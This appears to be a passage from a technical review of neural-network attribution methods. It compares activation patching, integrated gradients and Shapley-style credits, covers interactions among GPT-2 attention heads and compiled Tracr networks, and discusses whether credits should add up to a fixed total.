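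The bound explains why Vig and colleagues saw so little interaction among attention heads. Changing one pronoun moves both the heads and their bypass only a short way. But the bound is only an upper limit, so a distant baseline can also produce little or no interaction if the network is close to linear between the baseline and the input.

### Compiled networks

Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested 129 transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into weights. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 10⁻⁵ for every mediator and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the mediator changed the output.

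The reason is that Lindner and colleagues designed Tracr to give each variable in the program its own set of dimensions in the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others. Each operation reads only the variables that the program gives it. One of their examples computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". One layer marks each "x" with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks. Patching the mark at one position changes the average by the same amount whatever the other marks are, so restoring and corrupting give the same result.

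Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, which most transformers use to rescale the residual stream. The rescaling depends on everything in the stream, so each component's effect depends on the others.

Interaction returns when a single operation reads two values that both change. Suppose a program outputs 1 if two counts are equal and 0 otherwise, and the counts go from (2, 2) on the corrupted input to (3, 3) on the clean one. The output is 1 on both inputs, so there is no change to divide. Restoring the first count in the corrupted run gives (3, 2) and lowers the output by 1, so the pure effect is −1. Corrupting the first count in the clean run gives (2, 3) and also lowers the output by 1, so the total effect is 1. The interaction is the total effect minus the pure effect, which is 2.

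These results limit what we can learn from testing attribution methods on compiled networks. Researchers have used Tracr programs to evaluate methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. In most of these programs, a method that measures the pure effect and one that measures the total effect would get identical scores. If the effects also add at every point between the two inputs, every integration path gives the same credits. Such a test can show that a method is wrong, but it can't help us choose between methods that treat interactions differently.

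### Hand-set image networks

The hand-set AttributionLab networks of Zhang and colleagues also come with known answers. The main one decides which colour covers the most pixels in an image, by detecting each colour and counting. The design fixes four things:

- which pixels matter, namely those in the coloured patches and not those in the background;
- the sign of each pixel's effect, since pixels of one colour raise that colour's score and lower the others';
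- the relative size of the effects, because adding or removing any relevant pixel changes the count equally;
- the right baseline, which is the background colour.

The baseline made a large difference. Integrated gradients passed the test when the baseline was the background colour (red, green and blue values of 20 out of 255) and failed when it was pure black, although the two colours look almost identical. To pass, Zhang and colleagues required a score of at least 0.5 on a measure that combines how much of the credit falls on relevant pixels with how many of those pixels receive it.

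This ground truth doesn't specify how to divide credit among hidden neurons. It also marks whole pixels, so it doesn't specify how the red, green and blue values should share credit for a colour that the network detects only when all three match. Two methods could divide that credit differently and both agree with the ground truth.

Zhang and colleagues also used their networks to check the insertion and deletion tests described earlier. They ranked attribution methods by each test and compared the rankings with the one from the known answers, finding correlations of 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. When they added channels that respond unpredictably to colours outside the designed set, as a trained network might respond to unfamiliar images, the correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.47. The results of a test that changes pixels can therefore depend more on how the network handles unfamiliar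 images than on how accurate the attributions are.

### Language models

For trained networks, Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 in three sizes and models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They patched attention heads one at a time in both directions and ranked the heads by their average effect in each direction over many prompts. They ran the patched networks in full instead of estimating the effects from gradients, so approximation error can't explain the differences.

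One of the tasks is *indirect object identification*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". In the *greater-than* task, a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32. These are the rank correlations between the two measures in GPT-2 small:

| Task | Baseline prompt | Correlation |
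|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Based on the 2020 study | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object identification | New names, none repeated | 0.509 |

The two rows for indirect object identification are the best evidence that the baseline matters, because the network and the task are the same in both. A more distant baseline lowers the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also gradually moved the patched activation of six heads from its actual value to its baseline value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts when only one of the two movements changes.

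The two measures can disagree more in larger models. With new names, the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, and on the greater-than task it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. But these low figures probably overstate the practical problem. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, and if most of them have almost no effect on the task, their order is close to arbitrary under either measure. Comparing the measures on the heads that do affect the task is more informative.

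### Which heads each ranking misses

Earlier researchers had worked out by hand how GPT-2 small finds the indirect object, and traced this to a circuit of 26 of its 144 heads. Some heads detect that a name is repeated. *S-inhibition heads* use this information to steer the model away from the repeated name, and *name movers* copy the other name to the output. The circuit also includes backup name movers, and negative name movers that lower the right answer's logit.

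The output here is the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. L9H9 means layer 9, head 9, counting from 0. The baseline uses new names with none repeated.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Total effect | Rank by pure | Rank by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
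| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Detects repetition | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring head L9H9 raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head, but corrupting it lowers the difference by only 0.294. Averaging the two orders of switching gives it a credit of about 1.43. Restoring L9H6 raises the logit difference, but so does corrupting it, so the sign of its credit depends on the order.

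L8H6 has the opposite pattern. It is the most important head when the rest of the network is at its actual values, but restoring it with the rest at baseline has almost no effect. The baseline prompt has no repeated name, so the later heads can't use information about the repetition.

The circuit has 26 heads. The top 26 heads by pure effect include 14 of them, and the top 26 by total effect include 19. The total-effect list includes all nine heads that help to detect the repetition, while the pure-effect list includes only one. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank 4 to 12 by pure effect and 15 to 128 by total effect, though only one of them falls outside the top 26 by total effect. Both rankings put the negative name movers last because they sort by signed effect, and sorting by absolute value would find them.

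This doesn't make the total effect the better measure in general, because the circuit was identified partly by knocking heads out, which is closer to corrupting than to restoring. The ranking also depends on the baseline. If we only swap the two names, the total effect ranks four heads that help detect the repetition, including L5H5, outside the top 26.

The pure effect also varies a lot across pairs of prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation across the 1,000 pairs is larger than its average.

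### Interactions between groups of heads

We can't tell from a head's interaction which other parts of the network it interacts with. For example, three of the four backup heads that behave like name movers matter about as much after we corrupt the name movers as before. They should matter more if their negative interactions came from doing the same job as the name movers. L10H2, a different kind of backup head that copies both names, has a small interaction of −0.074, but its total effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 once we corrupt the name movers.

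To find out which heads depend on each other, we have to corrupt them together. The loss is 1.214 from corrupting L8H6 alone and 1.082 from corrupting L5H5 alone, but corrupting both gives a loss of about 1.79, which is 0.503 less than the sum. L8H6 uses information that L5H5 helps to supply, so adding the separate losses counts part of the loss twice. The overlap is complete in the two-route network, where the separate losses add up to 2 but the joint loss is 1.

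In the greater-than task, corrupting one of the layers between the attention layers lowers the output by 0.374, and corrupting another lowers it by 0.517. Corrupting both lowers it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the separate effects, 0.891. Each layer partly compensates when the other is corrupted, so testing them one at a time underestimates their combined effect.

The largest example divides all 144 heads into the circuit and the rest. Corrupting every head lowers the logit difference by 3.68, but corrupting only the 26 in the circuit lowers it by *more*, 4.75. The remaining 118 heads help when the circuit is intact and do harm when it isn't. We can therefore divide the 3.68 in two ways:

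| Order of corruption | Circuit | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Other heads first | 2.24 | 1.44 |

Both rows add up to 3.68, apart from rounding. The average of the two orders gives about 3.5 to the circuit and 0.2 to everything else. One could truthfully report that the other heads help, do harm, or have almost no effect.

### Interpolating inputs or activations

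Running the network once for every component is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, compares two ways of doing this with integrated gradients. One moves the input from its baseline to its actual value and lets the network compute the hidden activations. The other keeps the input at its actual value and moves the activations in a straight line, one layer at a time.

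The input and activation versions resemble the traced curve and the fresh line, but neither matches exactly. The input version multiplies average slope by total change, which, as before, gives m in the two-route network 1/3 instead of 2/3. The activation version holds the direct input at 1 while m moves from 0 to 1, so it gives m a credit of 1, the total indirect effect, as expected from a method meant to approximate corruption.

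With only one step, the input version uses a single gradient. Arora, Wu and colleagues point out that this gradient is taken at the baseline input, while the simplest gradient method uses the gradient at the actual input. For m, these two gradients give 0 and 1, the same as the pure and total effects.

Mueller and colleagues score a method by using it to rank a network's connections. They keep the top-ranked connections, set the others to their baseline activations, and measure how much of the logit difference survives. They repeat this for circuits of many sizes and compute two scores across them. One is the average distance from the full network's behaviour, and the other is average performance, which can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out connections that hurt performance. They also trained a small transformer to use a known circuit and tested how well each method ranks that circuit's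 connections above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 on this test, and a random ranking is expected to score 0.5.

| Test | Inputs | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Known circuit (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Distance from full network, average of 11 settings (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Performance, average of 11 settings (higher is better) | 1.56 | 1.30 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the input version does best overall. It also takes less computation, because the activation version repeats the calculation for every layer. But the input version's lead in distance comes entirely from Llama 3.1 on two sets of science questions, where it scores 0.11 and 0.22 against the activation version's 0.30 and 0.37. On the other nine settings, the activation version is very slightly ahead. The input version's lead in performance is more consistent, and it scores better in nine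 of the 11 settings. Both versions used only five steps, so some of the differences may come from numerical error.

The known circuit is evidence for the activation version, but it is only one small network. We also know only which connections belong to that circuit, not what share of the output each should get. Two methods can therefore both rank every connection correctly and still divide the credit differently.

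Exact patching corrupts each connection and measures the loss directly, but its results were inconsistent. It did very well at indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with a distance of 0.02. On the same task in Qwen2.5, its distance was 0.49, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for the two gradient methods. On the known circuit it scored 0.28, worse than a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow. They also point out that it tests each connection separately, while the benchmark removes many at once.

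## Whether the credits should have to add up

Researchers disagree about whether it is worth requiring credits to add up to a fixed total, a property called completeness. Methods that satisfy completeness need a rule for dividing the credit for interactions between parts, whereas patching one part at a time does not.

### What a fixed total provides

Completeness gives credits a definite scale. If y rises by 1, a credit of 1/2 is half of the rise. We can also use the total to find omissions. In the two-route network, the conductance of m is 2/3, so the remaining 1/3 must have come by a route we haven't counted.

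A fixed total also makes layers comparable. In the two-route network, removing x lowers y by 1, while removing the direct input and m one at a time produces losses totaling 2. By this measure the hidden layer looks twice as important as the input that drives it. Complete credits avoid this mismatch because they add up to 1 at both layers.

But comparing layers only works if their baselines match. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a 2024 post by Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, defends integrated gradients but warns about using average activations as the baseline. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the two-route network. The average of x is then 1/2 and the average of m is 1/4. The output neuron computes 0 from these two averages, but the average of y is 1/6. The credits of the direct input and m add up to 1, while y at the actual input is only 5/6 above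 its average.

One reader of the post didn't think we need completeness, doubted that any sensible method could provide it, and saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline. One of the post's authors replied that credits need some kind of bound to count as attributions, and asked whether the reader also rejected Shapley values. Both said they weren't very confident.

The author's reply is a good argument for having a scale, but patching results also have one, because they are in units of the output. If removing m lowers y by 1, that number has a clear meaning whatever the other parts do.

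### What the total costs

Switching one part of the two-route network between its baseline and actual values changes y by 0 or 1. When a method gives each part a credit of 1/2, that number comes partly from the network and partly from the method's rule for dividing a joint result.

A complete list of credits also needn't predict what happens when we remove a part. For example, an output neuron could compute ReLU(d + m − 1) or min(1, d + m), where d is the direct input and both d and m go from 0 to 1. The straight line and the Shapley value give d and m 1/2 each in both cases. But resetting m to 0 removes the whole output in the first case and none of it in the second. Completeness only lets us predict the effect of resetting every part at once.

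No other list with one number per part can predict the effect of every removal either. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the loss from removing several parts together is the sum of their separate losses plus a cross term for every group of two or more of those parts. The 26 heads in the circuit for indirect object identification have about 67 million such groups. The cross terms can be large enough to reverse the sign of a head's effect. Removing head L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.25, but lowers it by 0.27 if the name movers have already been removed.

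Completeness is also easy to achieve without learning much, since any weights that add up to 1 at each step of a path will do. Apollo Research's post contains another example. If we can rotate the axes of a hidden layer, then for any input to any network we can point one axis in the direction the activations moved, and the straight-line method gives that axis all the credit. In the two-route network, we could replace d and m with their sum and their difference. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the difference stays at 0, so the sum gets all the credit, which is 1.

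In the comments, one of the authors calls this answer trivial for a single input and says this is why they look at many inputs together. They combine the credits by taking the root mean square, so that positive and negative credits don't cancel. Credits of 1 and −1 average to 0, but their root mean square is 1. The combined numbers no longer satisfy completeness. The authors accept this because they want to know how strongly two neurons are connected, which doesn't require the credits to be shares of a total.

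### Complete credits and small changes to the input

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what complete credits tell us about small changes to an input. They have two uses in mind. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether to raise or lower some figure, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Their theorem has three conditions:

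- The method is complete and linear. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the credit it would get for its own function alone.
- The question is about how the output behaves when one input moves by up to some distance δ from its actual value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside that range.
- The model could be any member of a rich class. For any behaviour we want to test for, the class has to include models that behave that way within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

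Under these conditions, no test that uses only the credits can distinguish two local behaviours better than guessing. In the worst case, the probabilities of recognising each behaviour add up to at most 1, the same total as for a coin flip.

Three functions of a single input show why. Let x go from 0 to 1, and let

f₁ = x

f₂ = min(2x, 1)

f₃ = 3x − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

All three functions rise from 0 to 1 overall, so any complete method gives x a credit of 1. But near x = 1 the first is rising, the second is flat and the third is falling. The general proof works the same way. We choose any behaviour near the actual input, then change the function farther away so that its value at the baseline gives the credit we want.

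We therefore can't tell from a credit of 1 whether raising x further would help, or conclude from a credit of 0 that the model ignores x. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that made the second inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' measured survival.

The theorem doesn't affect questions about the baseline itself. In all three functions, the credit correctly measures the effect of resetting x to 0, which lowers the output by 1. Nor does the theorem affect how to divide interactions, because the models in the proof are additive and every path gives them the same credits. All complete and linear methods agree on these models, although Sarpong and Commey cite the theorem as showing that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

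The theorem also doesn't show that the fixed total causes the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues attribute it to both completeness and the distant baseline, but removal also gives x a score of 1 in all three functions, even though it isn't a complete method in general. The gradient at x = 1 does differ across the functions, with values of 1, 0 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes.

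A worst case says little about typical models, so they also prove a result about averages. Take models of the form ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and x = 1, and baselines whose average is 0 and whose average square is between 1/2 and 1. The sign of the credit then differs from the sign of the slope for more than a quarter of the models. (The paper's statement of this result leaves out the condition that the baselines average 0, but its proof relies on it.)

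They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the credits had predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but did no better than guessing on images. The image tests changed single pixels, which usually have little effect by themselves.

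Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model to find out. For ten pixels of a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the cases where changing the pixels by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how sharply the model's output can change as its input changes.

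### Reporting the interaction

If the trouble comes from dividing interactions, we can leave them undivided, as VanderWeele's three-way decomposition does. For the two-route network, we would report a pure effect of 0 for each route and an interaction of 1.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue for treating interactions as findings, as epidemiologists do. They cite a study of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, in which alcohol increased the risk for younger people and reduced it for older ones. A single effect for alcohol would have hidden this difference. Similarly, a large interaction in a network is a sign that a component's effect depends on the prompt or on other components.

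The list still depends on where we start. If we start from the baseline and add parts, the direct input and m each get 0, and the interaction gets 1. If we start from the actual input and remove parts, the direct input and m each account for a loss of 1, and the interaction is −1. Both lists add up to 1, and we can calculate either from the other, but a reader who sees only the first may get a very different impression of m from a reader who sees only the second.

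With more parts, the number of interactions soon becomes unmanageable. *Interaction indices* shorten the list by giving credit only to single parts and small groups, usually pairs. They differ in how they assign the credit for larger interactions to those parts and groups.

The *Shapley-Taylor index*, which Sarpong and Commey trace to work by Dhamdhere and colleagues, requires us to choose the largest group size k. Each group smaller than k gets only the interaction that appears when its members change and everything else stays at the baseline. The index divides all larger interactions among the groups of size k. With k = 1 it is the ordinary Shapley value, so it gives the direct input and m 1/2 each. With k = 2 it gives 0, 0 and 1. In the four-route network, where the output needs all four routes, the result changes with every choice of k:

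| Largest group size k | Credit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 to each of the 4 routes |
| 2 | 1/6 to each of the 6 pairs |
| 3 | 1/4 to each of the 4 triples |
| 4 | 1 to the group of all 4 |

Only k = 4 avoids dividing the joint effect. For n parts in general, that takes a list of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers.

*Integrated Hessians* apply the straight-line method twice. The first application gives each input a credit, and the second divides each input's credit among all the inputs. The part of one input's credit that goes to another input counts as interaction between the two.

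For the output neuron of the two-route network, suppose we move in a straight line from (0, 0) to some point (d, m) with d + m above 1. The line crosses the threshold after a fraction 1/(d + m) of its length, so the direct input's credit is d × (1 − 1/(d + m)). We now treat this credit as a function of d and m and divide it along the diagonal to (1, 1), where d = m = t:

part that stays with the direct input = ∫ (1 − 1/(4t)) dt ≈ 0.327

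part that passes to m = ∫ 1/(4t) dt ≈ 0.173

Both integrals run from t = 1/2 to t = 1, because the credit is 0 before that. The credit of m splits in the same way, so the method reports about 0.33 for the direct input alone, 0.33 for m alone and 0.35 for the pair. About two thirds of the total goes to parts that do nothing alone, even though the list has an entry for the pair. The method satisfies completeness, but it still needs a path, and the straight line goes through states where both parts are partly on.

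### Reporting a range

Another option is to report the full range of credits that integration paths can give when each coordinate moves only towards its final value. Every method that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity averages over such paths, so its credits lie within that range.

In the two-route network, the range is 0 to 1 for both the direct input and m, which is accurate but not very helpful. If the baseline is x = 1/2, the path starts at (1/2, 0) and the ranges shrink to 0 to 1/2 for the direct input and 1/2 to 1 for m. Then m gets at least as much credit as the direct input whichever path we choose.

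Checking only the paths that switch each part completely, one at a time, can make the credits seem more certain than they are. In the earlier example of y = x²m, with both coordinates going from −1 to 1, the two orders agree, giving 0 to the direct input and 2 to m. But if we raise the direct input to 0, then m to 1, and then the direct input to 1, the direct input gets 2 and m gets 0. With thousands of neurons, finding the true range of credits would require searching a huge number of paths.

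### Starting from the question

We can also give up on a general-purpose credit and choose the measure that answers a particular question. For the two-route network, the answers are:

| Question | Measure | Direct input | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does y fall if we reset this part to its baseline value? | Total effect | 1 | 1 |
| How much does y rise if we restore only this part? | Pure effect | 0 | 0 |
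| As x rises from 0 to 1, how much of the rise in y comes through this part? | Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| If x rises slightly above 1, how fast does y rise through this part? | Slope along the route | 1 | 2 |

The rows don't contradict one another, because they describe different changes. Only the third row has to add up to 1. An engineer who wants to delete a neuron needs the first row, and the second and third would be misleading.

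This settles many apparent disagreements, but not all. For an image, the third question also requires us to say how the pixels change together. The image could brighten evenly from black or sharpen gradually from a blur, and the neurons' credits could differ between the two. If neither process means anything to the person asking, the question doesn't determine which path to use.

The question "How much of the output is due to m?" doesn't specify a change, so no row of the table answers it. Often the person can ask about a specific change instead. But sometimes there is a fixed amount to divide, such as a telephone bill or an insurance premium, and then the credits must add up to that amount. Experiments on the network can't determine each part's fair share of a joint result, so the people involved have to agree on a rule.

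A complete method can also require less computation. For measuring a single effect, one patch takes less computation than integrated gradients, as noted in the LessWrong discussion. But measuring every connection between two layers of d neurons takes d² runs with patching, and about d times the number of steps with integrated gradients. With 1,000 neurons per layer and 20 steps, that is a million runs against 20,000. Here the credits are a quick way to find connections worth testing, and it matters little whether they add up.

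### What to disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things that a study should report with its attributions:

1. the model and the exact output under study, such as a raw score or a probability;
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing of the credits before display;
3. the baseline;
4. what it means for a feature to be absent;
5. the path or the sampling of orders, including the number of steps;
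6. which axioms the method satisfies and which it doesn't;
7. the approximation error and any randomness;
8. whether the credits change when the model's weights or the training labels are random;
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. known failures of the method that could apply.

They offer the list as a proposal, not an established standard. Before reporting that two methods disagree, they also suggest checking that both use the same output, features, baseline and definition of absence, and that approximation error is small.

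By this standard, "m gets 2/3 of the credit" is incomplete because it leaves out that the output is y, that x goes from 0 to 1, that the activations follow the curve the network traces, and that the skip connection counts as a separate part. Given these details, someone who got 1/2 could see that the difference comes from the path.

Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers the credits of inputs and excludes studies of a network's internal parts. Researchers doing those studies would also need to report whether they restored or corrupted a component. None of the checklist's ten items requires reporting the size of the interaction or the credits that another path would give. Reporting the interaction of 1 alongside the 2/3 would warn readers that the credit depends on the choice of path.
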